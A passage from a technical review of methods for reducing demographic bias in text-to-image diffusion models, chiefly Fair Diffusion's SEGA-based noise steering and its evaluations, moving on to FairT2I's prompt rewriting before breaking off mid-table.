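Fair Diffusion picks a group for each image and steers the model toward it, whereas ENTIGEN leaves the proportions to the model. Friedrich and colleagues steer the model by adjusting the noise estimate during denoising, without changing the user's prompt.

### One request for a firefighter

Suppose a user types "a photo of the face of a firefighter", and the operator wants half of the firefighters to be women. Fair Diffusion handles the request in four steps:

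1. The program looks for the subject of the prompt in a lookup table, a list of terms that need correcting. The entry for "firefighter" holds two *edit prompts*, "female person" and "male person". These are short texts that the model receives separately from the user's prompt.
2. The program picks a group at random, with probabilities equal to the target shares. Here, each gender has a 50% chance.
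3. If it picks a woman, it steers toward "female person" and away from "male person". If it picks a man, it swaps the two directions.
4. The model generates the image from the user's original prompt, and after the first few denoising steps the program adds the steering.

Fair Diffusion steers an image without first generating an ordinary picture and retouching it. Friedrich and colleagues generated each image twice from the same starting noise, once with steering and once without, but only so they could compare the results.

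Anyone running the system can write the lookup table, but it is the least developed part of the design. The researchers steered all of the roughly 150 occupations in their experiments, whether or not the default images were skewed, so they didn't test whether a table can identify the prompts that need steering. They leave automatic detection of biased prompts to future work. A table that searched only for the word "firefighter" would also match "a female firefighter" and steer half of those images toward men. A public service would therefore need a rule for prompts that already state the attribute.

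*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, gives two reasons not to just insert the word "female" into the prompt. Changing the prompt often changes the whole picture, and finding the right place for the new word takes some understanding of language, especially if the prompt only implies the biased concept, as "someone putting out a house fire" implies a firefighter. Separate edit prompts avoid the placement problem, but a simple lookup table would probably still miss the implied concept.

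### The extra term in the noise estimate

The steering comes from Semantic Guidance, or SEGA, an image-editing method from Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *SEGA*. Fair Diffusion could use a different editing method, but its published results rely on this one. SEGA adds a term, γ, to the formula for classifier-free guidance:

guided estimate = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x)] + γ

To calculate γ for an edit prompt e, the program first takes a difference:

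ψ = ε(x, e) − ε(x)

ψ is how much the noise estimate changes when the model receives the edit prompt instead of no prompt. The program uses ψ as it is to steer toward the edit prompt and reverses its sign to steer away.

The program then keeps only the largest values:

γ = s_e · ψ where |ψ| is at or above its λ-th percentile, and 0 everywhere else

The *edit scale* s_e sets the strength of the steering, and the *threshold* λ sets what fraction of values it leaves alone. At λ = 0.95, the program keeps the 5% of values furthest from zero, positive or negative. Brack and colleagues found that 1–5% of the values were enough to make the changes they wanted. If there are several edit prompts, the program calculates a separate term for each and adds them.

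Brack and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "a portrait of a king". Steering away from "male" and toward "female" turns the king into a queen, because the royal part of the prompt still applies.

Fair Diffusion also steers in both directions at once. Without the threshold, and with the same edit scale for both edit prompts, the two terms would simplify to

γ = s_e · [ε(x, "female person") − ε(x, "male person")]

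The estimate without a prompt cancels out, and so does anything the two edit prompts share, such as the presence of a person. This leaves the difference between a woman and a man, as the model has learned it. This may be why Friedrich and colleagues got better results when steering in both directions than when steering only toward the chosen group.

The wording of the edit prompts matters for the same reason. Results were worse when the researchers steered toward "female person" and away from "male person, female person", because steering away from "female person" partly undid steering toward it. They also had less success with edit prompts containing "gender" or "non-binary person", which Stable Diffusion seems to have learned little about. The method can only steer toward concepts that the model has already learned and that someone can describe.

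### A small example of the threshold

In this example, the program has picked a woman, and the noise estimate has only eight values. λ is 0.75, so the program keeps two of the eight, and the edit scale is 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change caused by "female person" | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Keep the largest two, multiply by 4 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
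| Change caused by "male person" | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Reverse the sign, keep the largest two, multiply by 4 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total added to the noise estimate | 0 | −2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two edit prompts move value 2 in opposite directions. After the program reverses the sign for "male person", the two terms have the same sign and add up to −2.8. Both edit prompts raise value 5, so after the reversal their terms mostly cancel. The other six values stay the same, but without the threshold the steering would have changed them too.

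Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally works on a compressed image made of four channels, each a grid of 64 × 64 values, or 16,384 values in all. The code distributed by Hugging Face applies the threshold to each channel separately. At λ = 0.95, it keeps about 205 of the 4,096 values in each channel, or about 820 overall. It makes a new selection for each edit prompt at every step, so two edit prompts can change up to about 1,640 values per step.

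### Warm-up and momentum

The program starts steering only after a set number of denoising steps, called the *warm-up*, during which it leaves γ out of the noise estimate. The early steps largely determine the picture's layout and the later ones refine the details, so the pose, framing and background are already partly in place when the steering starts.

SEGA can also carry over some of the steering from earlier steps, which is called *momentum*:

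γ_t = (scaled and thresholded difference at step t) + s_m · ν_t

ν_(t+1) = β · ν_t + (1 − β) · γ_t

Here ν is a running average of past steering that starts at zero, s_m controls how much of ν the program adds, and β controls how slowly the average changes. If the steering keeps pushing a value in the same direction, momentum strengthens the push. If the direction keeps changing, the pushes tend to cancel out.

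For example, let s_m = 0.3 and β = 0.6, and suppose the basic push on some value is 1 at every step. With momentum, the push grows toward 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. The program also updates the running average during the warm-up, so after ten warm-up steps the first push that reaches the image is about 1.41. This makes up for some of the time lost by starting late. Brack and colleagues treat momentum as an optional refinement and found that most edits worked well enough without it.

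### What each setting trades away

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, their public code repository, give an example with settings for the firefighter prompt. Hugging Face's *Semantic Guidance*, the manual page for SEGA in the company's Diffusers software library, lists different defaults:

| Setting | Fair Diffusion example | Hugging Face default | Effect of a higher value |
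|---|---|---|---|
| Edit scale (s_e) | 4 | 5 | Stronger change, less like the unsteered image |
| Threshold (λ) | 0.95 | 0.9 | Fewer values change |
| Warm-up steps | 10 | 10 | More of the original layout survives, but there is less time to steer |
| Momentum scale (s_m) | 0.3 | 0.1 | Past steering counts for more |
| Momentum β | 0.6 | 0.4 | The running average changes more slowly |
| Guidance scale for the user's prompt (s) | 7 | 7.5 | Stronger pull toward the user's prompt |

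The main trade-off is in how strongly to steer. Friedrich and colleagues note that stronger settings would produce the requested group more reliably but alter more of the rest of the picture, so they chose fairly weak ones.

Image quality seems to be less of a constraint. Brack and colleagues found that an edit scale of 3 or 4 was enough for delicate changes, and that scales above 20 often caused no visible damage. However, a very strong edit may produce a picture that looks little like the original.

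For the threshold, they recommend at least 0.95 for most edits and 0.8–0.9 for changes to the whole image, such as turning a photo into a painting. The Hugging Face default is 0.9, which is in the whole-image range, so running Fair Diffusion with the library's defaults changes twice as many values per edit prompt as the repository's example does. A report of measured shares should state these settings as well as the guidance scale.

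The warm-up is harder to set for gender than for many other edits. Brack and colleagues say that a warm-up of 15 steps or more mostly limits the edit to details, while large layout changes need a shorter one, of around five steps. A beard is a detail, but the outline of the hair and the shape of the face may already be partly settled by step 10, in which case the steering has to undo some of what the model has drawn.

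### How much of the picture stays the same

The same starting noise, the unchanged prompt, the warm-up and the threshold all help preserve the original picture. Brack and colleagues plotted which values passed the threshold when they added glasses to a portrait of a young man. Those values closely matched the part of the face where the glasses appeared, even though nobody had marked that area.

*Deconstructing Guidance*, a later study of guidance, may explain why selecting the largest values works. It found that objects tend to produce large differences between noise estimates and correspond to structural edits, while backgrounds tend to produce small ones. Keeping only the largest values would then leave most of the background alone.

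Brack and colleagues compared SEGA with Composable Diffusion, an earlier method that also combines several noise estimates. When both methods had edited an image successfully, people judged SEGA's version to look more like the original 83% of the time and Composable Diffusion's 13% of the time.

Friedrich and colleagues compared SEGA with two ways of rewriting the firefighter prompt. Changing the prompt to "a female firefighter" altered helmets, clothes and backgrounds, but in two examples the person's apparent gender stayed the same. Adding ENTIGEN's phrase "irrespective of their gender" produced completely different pictures. SEGA changed the apparent gender each time and kept the composition. The comparison shows only a few images for one occupation, so it's good evidence about composition but weak evidence about how often each method succeeds.

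The threshold doesn't fully protect the rest of the image. A value that the steering skips at one step can still change later, because the network bases its next estimate on the whole altered image.

A bigger problem is that the threshold selects the largest differences, whatever they represent. If the model strongly associates women with makeup or long hair, steering toward "female person" may add those too. Brack and colleagues warn that their method inherits the model's stereotypes in this way. Similarly, when Friedrich and colleagues steered "A photo of a woman" toward different ethnic groups, the edits changed hair colour, hairstyle and lip colour as well as the shape of the nose, cheeks and chin.

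### Why there is no guarantee

There is a theoretical argument for SEGA, but it depends on an assumption that real models don't meet. Suppose the model's noise estimates were exactly right. Then the difference that SEGA uses would be

ε(x, e) − ε(x) = −σ · ∇ log p(e | x)

where p(e | x) is the probability that the noisy image x fits the edit prompt, σ is the noise level, and ∇ gives the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. Denoising subtracts the noise estimate, so adding this difference to the estimate would move the image in the direction that makes it fit the edit prompt better. It would be as if the model contained a classifier for "female person" that nobody had to train.

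In practice, a neural network produces the estimates, and their difference need not be the gradient of any classifier. Brack and colleagues conclude that SEGA's performance is not guaranteed, and cite Ho and Salimans on classifier-free guidance, which has the same weakness. The threshold moves SEGA further from the theory because it discards most of the gradient.

Even perfect estimates wouldn't guarantee a woman in every image that the program steers toward "female person". The steering makes a woman more likely, but the user's prompt also pushes the image toward whatever the model associates with firefighters. Which influence is stronger can depend on the settings, the occupation and the starting noise.

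### Results of SEGA's user study

Brack and colleagues generated 250 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the prompt "an image of the face of a random person", then edited ten features of each face, one at a time. They first tried to label the results with a classifier that was more than 95% accurate on real photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy on the generated images fell below 20% for some features, so they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them instead. Three people answered each question, with "Cannot Tell" as an option, and a label counted if at least two agreed. Each batch also included three real photographs as a check, and the researchers discarded the batch if a worker mislabelled any of them.

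The gender edits covered 241 images. A majority of annotators agreed on a label for 99.2% of these (about 239), and the edit succeeded in all of them. The true failure rate for similar images is therefore probably below 1.3%.

Most other features were nearly as reliable, and adding a feature worked 95% of the time on average. Gray hair succeeded in 91.2% of cases and baldness in 82.1%. Making someone bald requires a bigger change because long hair fills a large part of many portraits, and the researchers think their settings were too weak for it. Removing a feature worked 92.1% of the time on average.

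The perfect score for gender is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Fair Diffusion will always produce the group it picks. The prompt in the study named no occupation, whereas "firefighter" makes the model much more likely to generate men. The main result also combines edits toward women with edits toward men, so it doesn't give a separate success rate for each.

An operator who wants to control gender, age and race together needs several edits to work at once. Brack and colleagues tried two combinations of four edits:

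| Combination | Images | Success of each edit | All four succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add glasses, a smile, curls and a beard | 55 | 100%, 96.4%, 98.2%, 100% | 90.7% |
| Remove a smile; add makeup, a hat and a female appearance | 45 | 97.8%, 97.6%, 88.6%, 100% | 75.6% |

The researchers conclude that the edits don't interfere with one another, so the chance of getting all four depends only on the chance of getting each one. Their numbers aren't quite consistent, though. In the second combination, the four failure rates add up to 16%, so at least 84% of the images should have passed on all four features, but the reported figure is 75.6%. The first combination has a smaller gap of the same kind. This might be due to how the researchers counted images on which annotators disagreed.

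Changing apparent gender was the only demographic edit among the eight, and it succeeded every time. The results provide little evidence about whether a program can set gender, age and race independently, especially if the model has learned to associate them.

### Three age groups and a 70/30 target

Fair Diffusion can handle more than two groups by adding edit prompts. For age, Friedrich and colleagues used three groups and gave each a one-in-three chance. The program steered toward one edit prompt and away from the other two:

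| Age group | Steer toward | Steer away from |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | "child, young person" | "old person" and "middle-aged person" |
| 20–39 | "middle-aged person" | "child, young person" and "old person" |
| 40 and over | "old person" | "child, young person" and "middle-aged person" |

The wording is odd, since few people would call a 25-year-old middle-aged or a 45-year-old old. The age ranges match the categories used to measure the results, and the edit prompts only push the image roughly toward them. An operator who wanted different age ranges might have to find new edit prompts by trial and error.

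Targets other than an even split use the same edit prompts. For 70% women and 30% men, the program steers toward women with a probability of 0.7 and toward men with a probability of 0.3. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a user could match a country's workforce statistics this way. They describe the 70/30 case but didn't test it. Testing it would be useful because errors that cancel out at an even split would show up at 70/30. The same control can also make images less diverse, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, an operator could set the probability for men to 100%.

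Because the program makes a new random choice for each image, small batches can miss the target even if the steering never fails. With a 50/50 target and ten images, there is about an 11% chance that eight or more will show the same gender. With a target of 70% women and 30% men, only about 27% of ten-image batches will have exactly seven women. *FairGen* (2025) presents a later method that records what the system has already generated and uses that record, along with the prompt and the target, to choose the next group.

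### Access and computing cost

Fair Diffusion needs access to the model while it's running. The program has to pass the edit prompts through the text encoder, get a separate noise estimate for each, and change the combined estimate before the next step. To run SEGA with Hugging Face's library, a user has to load the text encoder, the denoising network and the scheduler, which updates the image at each step.

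Anyone can do this with Stable Diffusion, but a closed service typically takes a prompt and returns a finished picture, so its users can't change the noise estimates in between. The company running the service could build Fair Diffusion into it, one of the uses Friedrich and colleagues have in mind.

The model must also use classifier-free guidance. The researchers applied Fair Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, to DeepFloyd IF, which denoises pixels directly instead of a compressed image, and to Paella, which builds images from a fixed set of codes.

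The steering roughly doubles the main computation. Each edit prompt adds a noise estimate to the usual two per step, so the firefighter example needs four per step, or 200 instead of 100 over the library's default of 50 steps. The age example has three edit prompts and needs 250. The warm-up doesn't reduce the computation, because Hugging Face's code still calculates all the estimates during those steps to build up momentum. The code runs each step's estimates together as a batch, so on a graphics processor with spare capacity, the waiting time may increase by less than the computation does.

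Hugging Face has deprecated its SEGA code. People can still use it, but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes. Anyone who wants to use Fair Diffusion with a newer model will probably have to write the steering code themselves.

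## Fair Diffusion: how closely results match the target

Friedrich and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion on the roughly 150 occupations from their audit, with a target of half women and half men. They generated 250 images per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, labelled them with FairFace, and counted a result as balanced if women made up 46–54% of the images. They reported one median for the 86 occupations that leaned male in the training images and another for the 64 that leaned female. Both medians were well outside the balanced range without steering and inside it with steering.

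Individual occupations were less consistent. The six shown in detail, including firefighter, coach and designer, all ended up inside the band, but some others didn't. The clearest failure was "dishwasher". Given the words "the face of a dishwasher", Stable Diffusion mostly drew the front of a machine, and a search of LAION-5B mostly found machines too. Fair Diffusion attributes the failure to the word's ambiguity, which seems right.

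The median reveals little about how many occupations fell outside the band. Five occupations with 10%, 20%, 48%, 75% and 90% women have a median of 48%, which is inside the band, although four of the five are far outside it. The number of the 150 occupations inside the band, or the steering success rate for each gender, would be more useful. The program picks a group for every image, so the researchers could have calculated the success rates for both genders directly, but they report only the overall shares.

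### How many occupations would miss by chance

Fair Diffusion makes an independent random choice for each image, so some occupations would fall outside the band even if every edit worked. With 250 choices at even odds, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and the band extends only 4 points each way. About 28 of the 150 occupations would miss the band by chance alone, and the most extreme would have around 42% or 58% women.

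Friedrich and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining variation arises because gender isn't binary and appearance doesn't determine it. Coin flips are a simpler explanation for much of it. The edits probably worked almost every time if about 30 occupations missed the band, but many must have failed if 70 did. An operator who knows the batch size in advance could avoid the coin flips by steering exactly 125 of the 250 images toward each gender.

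The medians vary much less by chance. If every edit worked and FairFace made no mistakes, each median would usually be within about one point of 50%, so a four-point band is lenient. In the male-leaning group, for example, a median of 46% would pass, even though it could mean that 8% of the requests for women failed and every request for a man succeeded.

FairFace's errors also affect these measurements. At the error rates Lyu and colleagues found, a reading of 46–54% women corresponds to a true share of about 51–61%. More recent tests found near-perfect accuracy, which would mean the readings need almost no correction.

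### Age groups, other models and other edit prompts

For the age test, Friedrich and colleagues generated another 37,500 images of the same occupations. Stable Diffusion on its own mostly generated people who looked 20–39. Steering brought each of the three age groups to about a third of the images, within the four-point tolerance.

This result again describes the occupations as a whole. Each occupation has to meet three targets at once, which is harder than meeting one, so even if every edit worked, about 37% of occupations would miss the band for at least one age group.

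The researchers repeated the gender test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF and Paella. All three had a strong gender skew by default, and Fair Diffusion reduced it in each, so the method isn't specific to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The choice of edit prompts mattered more. All four alternatives to the main pair ("female person" and "male person") reduced the skew, but none brought the averages for both groups of occupations inside the band. The researchers chose the main pair after trying other wordings, apparently on the same occupations they used for the final test, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. An operator who wants to control another attribute would have to find and test new edit prompts, and the first reasonable wording may not be good enough.

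### Results for individual occupations

Other teams have since used Fair Diffusion as a baseline when testing their own methods. Their results may understate what Fair Diffusion can do, because the teams had more reason to tune their own methods than the baseline.

Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, report the shares for eight occupations, with 1,000 images of each from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gender labels from CLIP. Their method, EquiSteer, also picks a group at random, but it acts on the cross-attention layers. It removes the existing gender signal there and adds a precomputed one for the chosen group. The target was 50% women:

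| Occupation | No steering | Fair Diffusion | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 3.0% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| Doctor | 8.1% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Pilot | 15.0% | 73.9% | 41.6% |
| Technician | 0.7% | 55.3% | 37.5% |
| Fashion designer | 92.2% | 66.7% | 49.6% |
| Librarian | 80.6% | 70.0% | 52.7% |
| Teacher | 77.8% | 79.5% | 57.9% |
| Nurse | 99.3% | 83.8% | 56.8% |
| Average distance from 50% | 40.3 points | 16.7 points | 5.1 points |

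Fair Diffusion more than halved the average gap from the target and came close for CEOs, doctors and technicians. But it far overshot the target for pilots, and all four female-leaning occupations stayed mostly female. The share for teachers barely changed. With 1,000 images, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so chance can't explain the large misses.

If the program requested each gender half the time, the table also limits how often steering could have succeeded. Even if every request for a female nurse succeeded, those images would account for only 50 points of the 83.8%. The other 33.8 points would have to come from failed requests for male nurses, so at least about 68% of those requests failed. By the same calculation, at least 48% of the requests for male pilots produced women.

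The pilot result is strange because the model drew men 85% of the time without steering. A strong stereotype could explain why steering toward men failed for nurses, but not for pilots. SEGA's user study, which used prompts for "a random person", recorded no failed gender edits.

The test may have run Fair Diffusion differently from how its developers did. Gaintseva and colleagues wrongly describe it as requiring retraining. They also used different prompts, such as "A photo of a pilot", which doesn't specify a face, so the face may be smaller and harder to change. CLIP's labels are a less likely cause. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, CLIP missed women more often than men, which would make the measured share of women too low.

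Their tests of EquiSteer's parts suggest one reason Fair Diffusion might fall short. Adding the signal for the chosen gender without removing the existing one left an average gap of 16.5 points, almost the same as Fair Diffusion's. Removing the existing signal before adding the new one cut the gap to 9.5 points. Fair Diffusion does steer away from the other gender, but this may not be enough to cancel the gender the model associates with the occupation.

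### Unequal targets

Friedrich and colleagues write that Fair Diffusion can produce "arbitrary proportions", but they measured results only for equal targets. An even split is an easy test because failures cancel out when they are equally common in both directions.

The nurse result suggests that some targets may be unreachable. If at least 68% of requests for male nurses produce women, then requesting a man every time would still produce at least 68% women, so no setting of the probabilities could produce an even split. Stronger steering might, but it would change the picture more.

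*FairGen* directly tests unequal targets. Its method uses a language model to write two versions of the user's prompt, such as "a female computer programmer" and "a male computer programmer", and steers image generation along the difference between them. It also keeps a record of earlier images, which lets it avoid much of the random variation that comes from choosing each image's group independently.

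The researchers set six targets for the share of men. They defined the bias score as the average distance between the measured share and the target, so lower is better:

| Target share of men | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.982 | 0.863 | 0.772 | 0.673 | 0.583 | 0.482 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.836 | 0.802 | 0.734 | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.553 |
| FairGen | 0.272 | 0.261 | 0.248 | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.201 |

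Taken at face value, these numbers mean that Fair Diffusion missed every target by more than 50 points and did worse than no steering for targets of 80% and 100% men.

However, the formula as defined can't produce these scores. Without steering, the images are the same whatever the target, so the score should be the average share of men at a target of 0% men, and one minus that share at 100%. These two scores should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.464. The scores of 0.772 and 0.734 at a target of 40% are also impossible, because a measured share can't be more than 60 points from that target.

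The table doesn't show how far Fair Diffusion's results were from any target, so the claim that it can produce arbitrary proportions hasn't been reliably tested. The ranking may still be right, and FairGen may well give better control.

### Longer prompts and disagreements between tests

The table below lists other tests of Fair Diffusion. Lower scores are better, but the scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the score of the method each team proposed.

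| Test | No steering | Fair Diffusion | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairGen*: gender, short occupation prompts | 0.798 | 0.523 | 0.160 |
| *FairGen*: gender, longer prompts, Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.734 | 0.714 | 0.231 |
| *FairGen*: gender, longer prompts, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.730 | 0.452 | 0.267 |
| SelfDebias: gender, faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.317 | 0.227 | 0.009 |
| Text Embedding Steering: gender, six occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
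| Text Embedding Steering: race, six occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The longer prompts in *FairGen* describe people doing things, such as a construction worker laying bricks on the foundation of a new building. With Stable Diffusion 2, Fair Diffusion reduced the gender score by only 3% on these prompts, compared with 34% on short ones. The researchers conclude that its fixed edit prompts don't adapt to complicated requests. That may be part of the problem, but Fair Diffusion reduced the score for the same prompts by 38% on Stable Diffusion XL, so the model or the steering settings must also matter. All of these scores use the same faulty scale as those for the unequal targets, so they are rough evidence at best.

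Steering gender, race and age together produced little improvement. The combined score fell only from 0.709 to 0.682 on Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.759 to 0.723 on Stable Diffusion XL. FairGen's own method also performed poorly, scoring 0.601 and 0.658 respectively.

The SelfDebias row comes from *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025). Its method automatically sorts generated images into clusters, without anyone having to name the groups, then adjusts the network's internal values so that each batch spreads evenly over the clusters. The score is the distance from an even distribution. Fair Diffusion's score works out to roughly a 66:34 split, compared with 72:28 without steering. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas copied Fair Diffusion's score from a 2024 paper on another competing method, so this row isn't a new test.

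Fair Diffusion failed to improve the gender balance in only one test, reported in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026). Its imbalance score was 0.79, slightly worse than with no steering. The paper compares Fair Diffusion with its own method, Text Embedding Steering, which repeatedly adjusts the prompt's embedding during denoising and uses CLIP to check whether the unfinished picture looks like the chosen group. Kim, Kim and Baik generated 100 images for each of six occupations, labelled them with FairFace and repeated the test five times.

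This conflicts with Gaintseva and colleagues, who found a large improvement on the same model. The two tests share four occupations (CEO, doctor, nurse and teacher). The difference is far too large to be sampling error, so it probably comes from how each team ran Fair Diffusion, including the prompts, edit prompts and steering strength.

The tables from Kim and colleagues also seem to contain a mistake. The scores for unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.5 are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a different prompt, so at least one set of labels must be wrong.

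Fair Diffusion can substantially reduce gender skew, but how much depends on the set-up. Operators should measure its steering success rates on the model and prompts they plan to use before relying on it.

### Skin tone

Nizam and Davis tested how well Fair Diffusion controls skin tone, which its developers had demonstrated only with example images. They used Realistic Vision 5.1, a Stable Diffusion model tuned for realistic photos, and set a target of one third each for light, medium and dark skin. They generated 50 images for each of 30 occupations, grouped by social prestige into high (such as doctor), moderate (such as teacher) and low (such as janitor).

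They compared it with ENTIGEN, with their own target-based prompting, which names a group in each prompt, and with ITI-GEN, which adds extra prompt tokens that it learns from reference photos of each group. The table shows the alignment errors:

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
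| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| ENTIGEN | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |

Fair Diffusion reduced the average error by a third and beat the researchers' own method for moderate-status jobs, but it nearly doubled the error for low-status jobs. ENTIGEN and ITI-GEN increased the error for every job group by producing too many dark-skinned people. With ENTIGEN, 78% of people in high-status jobs and 93% in low-status jobs had dark skin.

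Nizam and Davis think the model responds more strongly to words for dark skin than to words for light skin. Their reason, similar to the one Fraser and colleagues gave, is that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, which is already the default for high-status jobs.

A simplified example shows how this could improve results for one group of jobs and worsen them for another. Suppose a program requests light, medium and dark skin a third of the time each. Requests for dark skin always work, but requests for light or medium skin have no effect. Without steering, about 2% of people in the high-status images had dark skin, and the program would raise this to 35%, close to the target. In the low-status images, it would raise the share from 48% to 65%, further from the target.

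This explanation fits Fair Diffusion's results but can't be complete. When Nizam and Davis applied their own method with skin-tone targets to prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime", each of the six skin types came within two points of its target. The default images for those prompts had mostly darker skin, so the requests for light skin must have worked. The explanation also doesn't easily fit ITI-GEN, which learns from pictures rather than words.

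Nizam and Davis don't state which edit prompts they used for Fair Diffusion in this comparison, and the method has no standard ones for skin tone. Small changes of wording affected the gender results, so better edit prompts might have improved the skin-tone results too.

The high-status baseline of 0.179 also doesn't match the rest of the paper. The researchers report that 69% of those images had type II skin, which counts as light, and fewer than 2% had dark skin. Those shares give an alignment error of at least 0.22. The higher baseline would make Fair Diffusion's improvement for high-status jobs larger but wouldn't change the failure for low-status jobs.

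### Image quality and off-target changes

The tests agree more closely on image quality. Fair Diffusion slightly weakened the match between picture and prompt in all of them. The CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 26.42 to 26.03 in Gaintseva and colleagues' test and from 29.31 to 28.79 in Kim and colleagues' test. The drops in *FairGen* were somewhat larger, at 3–6% for gender. Part of the decline may come from CLIP's stereotypes. If CLIP associates engineering with men, a good picture of a female engineer could get a lower score than an equally good picture of a male one.

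Steering several attributes at once may lower the score more than steering one. In *FairGen*, steering gender, race and age together reduced the score from 0.296 to 0.250 (about 16%) on Stable Diffusion XL, and by about 10% on Stable Diffusion 2.

Fair Diffusion had small, mixed effects on realism. Gaintseva and colleagues found that CMMD, which compares generated images with real photos, rose from 0.532 to 0.586, a slight decline in quality. FID, an older measure of the same kind, improved slightly in two other tests, from 72.37 to 71.22 in the figures that Vardhana and colleagues copied and from 275 to 270 in the gender test by Kim and colleagues. FID compares whole sets of images, so a more varied mix of people can improve it even if the individual pictures are no better.

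Fair Diffusion also added little computing time in *FairGen*'s tests. It took 13.1 hours to generate the benchmark images, about 7% more than the 12.3 hours without steering, even though each step needs more noise estimates. The FairGen method took 14.9 hours. Text Embedding Steering took about 37 seconds per image, compared with 3 for ordinary generation.

There is much less evidence on off-target changes. None of these tests measured how often steering for gender also changed a person's clothes, surroundings, age or skin tone. Nizam and Davis list this as a limitation of their evaluation.

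The closest substitute is a similarity score. In the gender test, Kim and colleagues compared each steered image with the unsteered one made from the same starting noise. They used two image models: CLIP, and DINOv2, which they used to compare visual structure. A higher score means the picture changed less:

| Method | CLIP similarity | DINOv2 similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | 75.9 | 0.53 |
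| ENTIGEN | 71.9 | 0.50 |
| ITI-GEN | 68.8 | 0.45 |
| Text Embedding Steering | 73.9 | 0.64 |

Fair Diffusion changed the pictures less than ENTIGEN and ITI-GEN did, which supports its developers' claim that steering preserves more of the original than changing the prompt does. Its advantage over ENTIGEN is small, though, given that ENTIGEN's phrase can produce a completely different picture. The similarity scores also count both wanted and unwanted changes, so turning a man into a woman lowers the score even if everything else stays the same. Fair Diffusion didn't improve the gender balance in this test, so at least some of its changes to the pictures served no purpose.

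## FairT2I and target-based prompting: sampling explicit group descriptions

FairT2I and target-based prompting name the demographic group in the prompt. This requires only text input, so unlike Fair Diffusion, it also works for users of closed services. A language model lists the groups that a prompt leaves unspecified, a program decides how often to request each one, and the image model receives an explicit description such as "a doctor with dark skin". FairT2I chooses the group for each image at random, while target-based prompting fills a quota for each group.

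### How FairT2I rewrites a prompt

Sakurai and Sato first ask a language model what biases could appear in an image generated from the user's prompt. The model returns a table of categories and their possible values. For "a headshot of a psychologist", it returned nine categories, including gender (male, female, non-binary), race (six groups), age, clothing, facial hair and setting. The program then draws values at random and adds them to the prompt.

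In the original design, the program appended the values to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". In a later version, a second language model worked them into the sentence, as in "A portrait of an elderly female person reading a book". Sakurai and Sato published the method with Yuki Koyama in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

This saves the operator from writing a lookup table like Fair Diffusion's, and it can handle prompts that nobody anticipated. But the program only requests groups in the language model's table, so if the model leaves one out, the result could be more skewed than before. Sakurai and Sato give the language model DeepSeek-V3's output for "nurse" as an example.

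The table can also include too many categories. For the prompt "inspiration", GPT-4o listed gender, race, age and profession, and the resulting pictures no longer matched the prompt. Values from different categories can also clash. If the program picked a value from each category in the psychologist table independently and with equal probability, two in nine requests would describe a woman with a beard or moustache.

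Sakurai and Sato built a web page where users can edit the table before generating images. Users can delete a category, add a value or move a slider to change how often the program requests each value. For example, a user who wants to vary only gender can delete the clothing and setting categories.

### From employment statistics to equal shares

The program also needs a probability for each group. Sakurai and Sato write these probabilities as a Boltzmann distribution, a formula borrowed from physics:

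p(z | prompt) = exp(s(prompt, z) / T) / sum over all z′ of exp(s(prompt, z′) / T)

Here s(prompt, z) is a score for how strongly the value z goes with the prompt, and T is the *temperature*. A high temperature shrinks the differences between scores, which brings the probabilities closer together.

One choice for the score is the logarithm of each group's share of the workforce. The formula then simplifies to

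p(z | prompt) = share(z)^(1/T) / sum over all z′ of share(z′)^(1/T)

At T = 1 this gives the workforce shares themselves. In the 2024 US figures that Sakurai and Sato use, women are 33% of CEOs. At T = 2 the program takes square roots, which are about 0.574 for women and 0.819 for men, so women get 0.574 / (0.574 + 0.819), or 41.2%. Applying the formula to two more occupations gives these target shares of women:

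| Occupation | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (statistics) | T = 2 | T = 5 | T → ∞ (equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
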